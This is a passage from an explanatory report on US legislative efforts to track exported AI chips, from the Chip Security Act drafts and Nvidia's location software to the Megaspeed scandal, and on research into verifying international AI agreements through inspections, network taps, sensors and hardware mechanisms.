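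Objections to a "kill switch" could have affected later drafts of the bill. The text the fund quoted in its reply to Nvidia says that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would restrict a chip according to its location). Whoever wrote this clause knew the label and wanted to prevent people from applying it to the bill. The fund claimed that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this clause only prevents officials from using the bill to demand them and does not stop manufacturers from adding them.

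The bill's plans for later requirements also became more modest. As introduced, it required the Commerce Department to assess within a year what "additional mechanisms" chips should have (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). The department would then tell Congress which ones to include in a second set of requirements (House text, Congress.wiki). A draft substitute from mid-July, published by the House Rules Committee, still had a section on secondary requirements. By 31 August, an amendment from Huizenga, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed two years for the assessment, called for "robust consultation with the public", and referred to "enhancements" to the mechanisms already required.

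The change came within weeks of the summons and Nvidia's statement, so the dispute may have encouraged it. But the trade associations had also asked in July for a longer technical review, and the two-year assessment with public consultation seems at least as likely to have been a response to them.

Foster still wanted to stop unlicensed chips despite the "kill switch" label. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It would require operators of advanced chips to have licences and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering, would only show where chips were.

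## Chip tracking in Congress and at Nvidia, August 2025 to December 2026

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so lawmakers often try to attach other measures to it. In August 2025 Representative Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the Chip Security Act to that year's bill. The draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, opened by declaring that American technology should be the foundation for AI worldwide.

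The attempt failed, as did the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the right to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act with White House support. A year later, the Chip Security Act came much closer to becoming law.

### Nvidia's optional software

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae.

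Reuters reported that customers could choose whether to install the location feature. The feature used remote attestation to identify the chip and estimated its location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than the H100 generation.

IAPS had proposed the same combination of signed replies and timing, but as a check on customers who might be cheating. An optional tool is of little use for that, because a buyer who planned to ship chips to China would not install it. A missing reply would be a warning sign only if replies were mandatory, since honest customers might also choose not to install the software.

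The software did weaken the claim that tracking was technically out of reach.

### A unanimous committee vote

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The House version had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors when Huizenga introduced it, according to a list published by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

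Supporters' main argument was again smuggling. A press release from the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, summarized by Asianet Newsable, cited the committee's own investigation, which had concluded that DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips. It also cited two criminal cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department had accused three Chinese nationals of smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and earlier in March it had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

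Those were accusations, but the second case was much larger than most earlier cases. At $37,500 per chip, the price in the Russian case, $2 billion would buy about 53,000 chips.

### How the deadlines slipped

The bill gave the Commerce Department more time and discretion as it advanced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version with the original. On 28 June 2026, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the next defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

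| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Companies must report possible diversion | Yes, within 180 days | Yes, within one year | Only if the department decides so |
| Department studies stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Department then requires them | Must | May | May |

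If the June version became law in late December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to study them and two more to require them. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that these are the latest permitted dates and wants the public to press the department to move faster.

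The June version also requires a study before the draft rules. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to propose and what they would cost, and 270 days to publish draft rules. The trade associations had wanted such a review before any legislation, but Huizenga's text requires it only after the law takes effect.

That review could determine how strict the tracking is, because the June text requires mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" the department's own recommendations. The March text had said "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, a department that did not want strict tracking could recommend mild measures and require only those.

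### Which chips and which checks

The June text covers products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, related classes and similar items, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Industry had already complained about the phrase "designed or marketed" when BIS used it in the October 2023 export rule.

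The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries, but not to chips in the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy chips that the law had not required to have a mechanism from an American data centre and ship them straight to China. This gap would be smaller if Nvidia met the requirement with firmware that it installed on its chips everywhere.

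The text accepts several ways of showing that a chip has not gone to a barred country:

- Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
- An American-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation the department trusts periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. An American company would also have to certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal.
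- A trusted server times the chip's replies to a signal, or "ping", using secure software or firmware.
- The chip's exporter uses another method, or a combination, that the department considers convincing.

In the second option, "attestations" means statements by a company, not the signed reports that a chip produces. The department could vary the checks by region or company. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company with its own data centre in Japan and require pings from a new customer in Malaysia.

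Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the first option because predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to prepare. She compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections. The case of the 2,400 chips in Malaysia supports her, since that smuggler had prepared for an inspection. But the text doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its regulations. The department's security plans for exported supercomputers had allowed inspections at short notice.

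Supporters have emphasised that the options help "air-gapped" data centres, which are cut off from outside networks. An inspector could count the chips there even though they could not respond to a ping. The options would also let a chipmaker comply without any tracking technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic supporter, has summarised the bill as tagging every chip that leaves the United States "so we can tell what country it goes to", which describes the third option well but not the first two.

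### What companies would report

The June text would let the department require companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check the result or repair the mechanism. The department could also require them to report evidence of tampering, such as attempts to disable the check or fake its result.

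This trigger is much easier to set off than the "credible evidence" of diversion that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had described. A slow reply often doesn't show where a chip is, and a broken chip does not reply. If companies had to report every such failure, BIS could receive many reports about chips that had never moved. How long companies get to investigate would therefore affect both their costs and how useful the reports are.

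The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argued that the bill did not permit government surveillance, because location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. The June text does not guarantee this, because it would let the department verify the ownership and location of any exported chip and keep a record of each chip's location and user. Companies would have to supply the information on request. The record would not show what the chips compute, but it would include data-centre locations that cloud companies want to keep confidential.

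The record might be the most useful part of the bill for investigators. A ping from Kuala Lumpur is more informative if BIS knows that the chip should be in Tokyo, which is why Rehman wants the record to be compulsory.

The text gives officials no power to switch off a chip they find in the wrong place. They could investigate the seller, refuse future licences or prosecute, since breaking the new rules would violate the main export-control law. Nothing in the text may be read as telling the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, so the department would have to rely on firmware and software that existing chips can run.

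The department could waive any of these requirements if it found that the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests. It would also have to find that its other export powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips without such a mechanism. The department would give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

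The bill also contains a weak version of CNAS's conditional export licensing. The department's first report would include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. The department would not have to relax any controls, so a chipmaker could pay for tracking without gaining any new market.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase that former congressman Todd Tiahrt later repeated in Townhall.

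"Untested" was fair if it meant untested at scale. The published evidence for pings on AI chips came from small demonstrations, none of which involved thousands of chips or someone determined to cheat. "Potentially infeasible" was harder to defend, because the bill allowed the use of inspections and inventories, which companies already know how to carry out.

The Action Fund had answered an earlier form of the objection, in which the trade associations wanted location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress acted. The fund quoted Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". It called the associations' demand a Catch-22, because they opposed the deployment that would supply the evidence. But Nvidia could have gathered that evidence without a law by running a trial with willing customers, or the government could have paid for a trial.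 A year of published results would have helped both sides.

The SIA also warned that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026. The same report describes a letter from companies that supported the bill. One signatory, GeoComply, sells location verification, so it might profit from the requirement.

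Tiahrt compared the bill and two others to a law he had voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. Congress took nearly 15 years to change the law. He also noted that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

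The satellite case shows that buyers can learn to do without American parts and that a rule written into law is slow to undo. It is a closer parallel to outright sales bans than to the Chip Security Act, which would leave chips on sale and allow a waiver. The Huawei figures concern a market where Washington had restricted Nvidia's sales and Beijing had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so they are weak evidence of whether a customer in Malaysia or Brazil would reject a chip because it responded to pings. They do suggest that the supply of foreign chips is growing, which could eventually give the department grounds for a waiver.

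CSET concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the methods, according to Infobae, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The article also called them the hardest to evade. The cost ranking is plausible because one server can test thousands of chips, while an inspector has to travel to each site and count them. It is good evidence that technical tracking would not be the expensive option, but it does not show how often compliant chips would fail the test.

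In November 2026 Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions that they could certainly comply, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this or reply to requests for comment. In early October it had answered the magazine with a statement that diversion of controlled American products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

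As the bill's sponsor, Foster had a reason to present Nvidia as able to comply, but his account fits the company's public statement on feasibility and the software it had already released. He said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on the government's response. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's legal team then contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it obeys export laws and will cooperate with the American authorities.

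The case became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List.

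Lawmakers in both parties now wanted to show that they were acting on chip exports, and Foster said the scandal had won the bill more support among his colleagues. But the bill already had support, as the committee had voted for it unanimously seven months before the Times report. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, shows that by mid-July senators planned to put the Chip Security Act in their version of the defence bill.

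Some of the anger was about legal sales. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are more capable than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records later showed that the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. A location check would not have flagged licensed chips in China, because the bill concerns illegal diversion.

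### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes the software as verifying where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it. According to CBS News, the requirement applies to "some" of these companies, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

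Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 of its data-centre chips. A single leading AI supercomputer contains about that many, so most of Nvidia's chips were still not covered.

The new rule fixes the main weakness of the optional version, because a neocloud that stops reporting now breaks its supplier's terms. Its effect will depend on how Nvidia responds when that happens. A company that would lose access to future chips has a strong reason to comply, unless it was set up to make one large purchase and disappear. Smugglers can also pose as other kinds of business. The chips that went to Russia passed through a pharmaceutical company, which a rule for neoclouds would not have covered.

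The Chip Security Act would go further than Nvidia's rule because it would apply to every designer of covered chips, and Nvidia could not withdraw the requirement if political pressure eased. But Nvidia's rule is stricter in requiring neoclouds to use technical verification, whereas the bill would accept an inventory.

Nvidia also said it was open to some government limits on chip exports. A Reuters report in The Standard called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

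### The hearing and the defence bill

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In her opening statement, Warren accused him of lying about smuggling. She said he had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that those chips were now reportedly appearing in data centres in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion.

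If the reports are right, the case is directly relevant to the bill's design. A count shows only where the chips were that day, and the reliability of a company's assurance depends on how well the company checked. Regular pings would have shown sooner that chips were missing, if the customer had been required to answer them.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also raised Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which location checks cannot detect. The Commerce Department had issued a rule on such rentals in November. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill under negotiation, would restrict these rentals and bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

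Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (a bill on chipmaking equipment) in the final defence package. Eastland's sources said that House and Senate leaders had already approved this and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory, so it apparently still allowed alternatives to pings.

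The White House was the main uncertainty. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the administration had helped draft the other two bills without endorsing them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Marketplace published that estimate before the hearing began and treated adding the measures to the defence bill as only a possibility. Eastland, writing after the hearing, thought Scott's approval greatly improved the odds.

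As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the package and negotiators had not released its final text, so the June provisions on reporting, waivers and deadlines might still change.

### Foster's next bill

The licensing bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027 would go further than the Chip Security Act, which would not stop a diverted chip from running. It revives the start-up block from his May 2025 plan and the earlier idea of operating licences, which CNAS, RAND and Petrie designed in 2024.

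Foster will be in a better political position than in 2025 because Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches also would not stop him.

The engineering would still be much harder than for tracking, and nobody has published a test of a licence check on an AI chip. Someone would also have to decide who issues the licences and how long a chip can run without a new one. Nvidia's objection that a built-in control is a gift to hackers did not apply well to location checks, but Foster's new bill would have to address it.

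## Treaty verification after the turn, 2024 to 2026

While Congress worked on chip smuggling, researchers kept studying how governments could verify compliance with a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argued that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules they could reliably verify. By July 2025, four longer studies had followed.

Some of the same people worked on both export controls and treaty verification. Onni Aarne co-wrote CNAS's paper on operating licences and the IAPS paper on location checks, then contributed to an Oxford-led study of treaties. Gabriel Kulp was the lead author on RAND's January 2024 paper about BIS's export exemption and later co-wrote a RAND-led study of treaties.

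Governments did less to make training verifiable. In April 2026 Ansari noted that the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order both relied on developers' own figures, while Britain relied on voluntary cooperation. None of the three had an independent technical way to check how much computation a training run had used.

### Which agreements states could verify

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on 27 November 2024, shortly before CNAS's paper on tracking exported chips. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote it, assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement and that the likeliest cheats were states with ample resources. They worked through three goals:

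- **Finding the chips.** Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately, but only if countries let the inspectors in. Chips that sign timed replies would reveal only their general location and spare everyone the visits, but they would need better protection for their keys.
- **Showing that known chips are not doing a large training run.** A data centre would keep a register of its work, and verifiers would repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trusted. The data centre would then have to show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a violation.
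- **Checking that a safety test used the right model.** A trusted execution environment (TEE) could run only code that both sides had approved, and confirm that the model under test was the one in use.

Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They worried most that developers could spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

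In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues argued that companies or countries that suspect their rivals of cheating will race ahead themselves, which leaves everyone in more danger. They thought hardware could reassure them by reporting on training runs and proving which chips are connected. They thought even offline licences could help, because a country would be more confident that its rivals were complying if the rivals' chips could not run without a licence.

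The Oxford study took a wider view of what governments might agree on. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could split training among small data centres at almost no cost, and that dangerous models might soon need far less computation. They also supposed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Their conclusions were:

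| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
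| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues said that verification of many agreements appeared possible without speculative technology. The table shows that the agreements that can be verified today mostly involve some form of sharing or pooling. Shavit's scheme and its successors were meant for agreements that regulate what data centres compute, which Harack and colleagues rated unverifiable in 2025. To make such agreements verifiable, they proposed special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could analyse secret material without revealing it. Harack was still arguing for such tools in *AI Verification* (April 2026).

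### Six ways to expose a violation

Mauricio Baker, who had studied nuclear inspections in 2023, led the most detailed of the four studies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They limited the problem to projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, and divided it into four questions:

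1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did known data centres do any large job that the developer left out?
4. Does anyone have a large cluster that they have not declared?

A country that cheats carefully will violate the treaty where inspection is weakest, so even perfect checks on declared data centres are of little use if it can build a secret one.

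Baker and colleagues then described six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could answer all four questions without the other layers.

| Layer | What would expose a violation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that conflict with the declared work | On sale, but probably too weak against a state |
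| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | Simple versions could fit existing servers; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip, plus repeated samples of work | Too much power use, or results that nobody can reproduce | Needs sensors, trusted computers and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or unconvincing answers | Could start soon |
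| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages or hacking | Already in use, with uncertain results |

In the first layer, a chip would sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model or an answer. Permanent secure boot would keep the owner from switching the certificates off. A limited version of these certificates already existed, and the UK AI Security Institute had run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But the software would also have to recognise a model's weights and data even when the owner was trying to disguise them, and nobody knew how to do that reliably.

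Certificates don't reveal undeclared clusters. The first layer would need chips that block prohibited work to address the fourth question. Even then, someone would first have to locate the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means.

The last three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. With so many people involved, a large violation would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggested letting employees see some of what their employer had declared and giving them regular private meetings with verifiers. A government could still confine the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and that team could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

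Baker and colleagues gave two reasons for combining layers. First, the layers have different weaknesses. If three of them each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and failed independently, a violation would escape all three only one time in eight. Second, people can expose an attack on the technology. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design. A state that altered its chips to deceive the verifiers would have to keep those employees quiet.

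They expected that the technical layers could be evaded until research had advanced a good deal, and found little or no work under way in early 2025 on most of the specific problems they listed. Funders had granted $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) in 2024, and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025. At most, the two years of funding would total $14.1 million, about 3% of the annual budget the administration later requested for BIS.

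### Why verifiers looked outside the chip

Shavit had relied on the chip's own firmware to keep accurate records. Baker and colleagues kept on-chip security as one of their layers but thought it faced the most severe security problems, because the same chip would both run the workload and report on it. Improving security might therefore mean delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip, while chipmakers earn more from speed and early release.

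A treaty also has to work between countries that distrust each other's suppliers. China would have to trust reports from chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States might have to trust reports from Huawei's. Neither had much reason for confidence, given the record of commercial products. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the protected computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

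A separate checking device avoids much of this because it can be simple and open to inspection, like the guarantee processor in a flexHEG. Governments could also attach some versions to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues put flexHEGs in the same category as the network taps.

**Network taps** copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange. Analysts would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. To cover all the traffic, a tap would have to reach the fastest links, which are proprietary and sometimes share a package with the AI chip; taps farther away capture less. Taps also can't read encrypted traffic without the key, so operators who encrypted the links between chips, as O'Gara and colleagues had suggested, would have to share the key with the verifier's equipment.

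**Sensors and recomputation** work together. Verifiers rerun random pieces of the declared work to check that it is genuine. Sensors record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which analysts use to estimate the total work the chips did. If the declared jobs account for much less than that total, the chips may also have done undeclared work.

These estimates will never be exact. Suppose a country has 10,000 H100s and the verifiers cannot account for 10% of their work. The country could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which would take almost four months at full speed to complete Shavit's Chinchilla-280B run. If it had 100,000 H100s, the same 10% could complete the run in eleven and a half days. Baker and colleagues therefore thought off-chip checks would best suit the early years of an agreement, when violations would still require a lot of computation.

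Whoever repeats the work could also learn the developer's secrets. Shavit's trusted cluster was meant to prevent this, and Baker and colleagues proposed dividing control of such a cluster. The Verifier would supply, secure and operate the machines, while the Prover would control the room around them, block radio signals, and make sure nobody left with a storage device.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world for later verification. One gateway could cover many chips, whereas precise sensing might require a device on every chip. But a gateway can't record what chips send one another inside the cluster, so verifiers would have to determine whether the declared work could explain the cluster's inputs and outputs.

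While other designers moved away from on-chip mechanisms, Petrie's September 2025 design built off-switches into the chip. He meant them to stop unauthorised use, not to verify training.

### Twenty mechanisms and their ratings

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 covers seven mechanisms for monitoring chips, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. He rated them on a four-point scale, and gave some of them more than one rating because a simple version was much closer to use than a secure one. These are examples from each level:

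| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | On-site inspection, power monitoring, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | Software location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG reports, off-switches |
| Speculative | Approval of training runs by several parties, limits on chip-to-chip links built into the chip |

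Ansari rated only one of the six verification mechanisms, on-site inspection, as deployable. He called this a structural mismatch, since the mechanisms a treaty most needed were also the least mature. CNAS's estimate for development, plus another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, makes 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari worried that by then China or others might have built up their own chip industries, so governments could no longer require the mechanisms by pressuring a few manufacturers.

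His ratings summarise published claims, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They help compare proposals but do not measure how well a mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. For example, he rated software that recognises AI training as deployable in cooperative settings because it had reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it against developers who disguised their work. He also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

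Ansari thought much of the debate about tampering treated very different attackers alike. A company avoiding a licence fee will mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded group might also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disrupt its voltage to make a check fail. A state can cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be too expensive. He worried more that a state might plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

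He concluded that tamper-evident hardware would be enough for a treaty. He also doubted that the 40,000 transistors Petrie had allowed for each block of his off-switch would be enough once designers added protection against power measurements and voltage attacks.

Ansari rated bandwidth limits built into the chip as speculative and limits in the surrounding infrastructure as near-term. This is compatible with the view of MIRI's researchers, who thought verifiers could probably introduce bandwidth limits with minor changes to existing technology, and who also relied on physical access and monitoring to enforce them.

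### Slowing training by limiting servers

The 2026 essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how governments could use outside checks to slow AI development at short notice. Like the fixed set, its plan relies on the fact that training across many machines needs far more communication than inference (running a finished model).

Inspectors could begin by replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections at internet speed. Simple devices could then limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. The essay estimates that Google's racks need only about 20 kilobytes a second. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month with the equivalent of about three million H100s. At roughly 100 H100s per rack, each rack handled about 6,000 tokens a second.

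In 2023, BIS had suggested a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, which is 10,000 times looser than 100 kilobytes a second, although the BIS limit applied to a whole set of up to 256 chips. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending one full update for Chinchilla-280B would take about 65 days.

This would stop the ordinary way of training a model across many racks, but not necessarily reinforcement learning. Most of that work consists of the model's own attempts, which are themselves inference, so developers might reorganise it to need little communication and do the rest on a small hidden stock of chips. The essay concludes that the current prototypes for checking inference would hardly slow training at all. It proposes three stronger measures, any one of which would probably be enough against today's methods:

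- **Account for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory.** Verifiers would repeat a sample of the declared inference, measure the resources it needed, and compare this with what the servers could provide.
- **Erase the servers' memory every few minutes.** The owner would then reload the approved model through a separate fast channel. Uploading even a 3-gigabyte undeclared model at 100 kilobytes a second would take over eight hours, so the next erasure would come long before it finished.
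- **Check outputs so closely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.** Existing prototypes left about 1%, because the same model doesn't always give exactly the same output when verifiers run it again.

To confirm an erasure, verifiers could make the chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from an agreed starting number, then request randomly chosen pieces of it. A chip that had kept something else in its memory would have to recreate the missing data and would answer too late. The check would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory, because a 1-gigabyte model takes up only about 0.005% of it.

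The essay reported no known demonstration of any of the three measures at the required level. A note added later is more optimistic and predicts prototypes of some of them within months. By the essay's estimate, the measures could delay training by at least a year, giving governments time to develop stronger security on the chips themselves. But this estimate came from about a week's work, and the essay predicted that it would fail if AI systems could quickly invent training methods that need less communication.

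Governments that wanted more certainty could gather the chips in a few places and switch some of them off. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is an example treaty that would limit the scale of training and some kinds of AI research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on MIRI's work to describe the technical side of such a regime. Every AI chip would be in a monitored building, and inspectors would have any chips powered down whose use they could not verify. This wouldn't depend on the security of any chip, but it could stop much harmless work.

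### What export tracking could do for a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals. Seven included a registry of chip locations, but only two included measures to detect illegal chip trade. Congress gave detecting illegal trade priority over a registry, but some of the measures it was considering would also be useful to a treaty.

Tracking would help most with new chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of each exported AI chip, which is close to the directory that Shavit wanted. The timing servers and firmware for location checks could also help verify a treaty. Better enforcement against smugglers would leave fewer chips unaccounted for when an agreement began. O'Gara and colleagues saw a further use in cooperation to keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups and rogue states, a goal that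 even rival governments might share.

However, a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover many chips that the bill leaves out, including those that stay in the United States and those that Huawei makes and sells in China. American companies would then have to reveal their data centres to a foreign or international verifier, not just to the US government. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out.

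China would have little reason to accept a tracking system whose certificates and records were under American control. Chinese officials would probably want to run some of the timing servers themselves. The likely cheater would also be a government, which could use a well-equipped laboratory to try to extract a chip's key.

Since location checks do not show what a chip is computing, verifiers would still need inspections, taps or recomputation at declared data centres.

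Tracking also cannot find hidden chips that have never reported to anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Its search had concentrated on large sites, so a government could certainly find more.

Satellite images reliably show data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could complete the Chinchilla-280B training run in about twelve days. As training methods improve, a violation will need fewer chips, and the building holding them will be harder to tell from an ordinary warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail.

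They also point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Starting to track chips years before a treaty would make that search easier, because tracked chips would replace older ones as they wore out. For this to work, governments would have to track the chips they keep at home as well as the ones they export.
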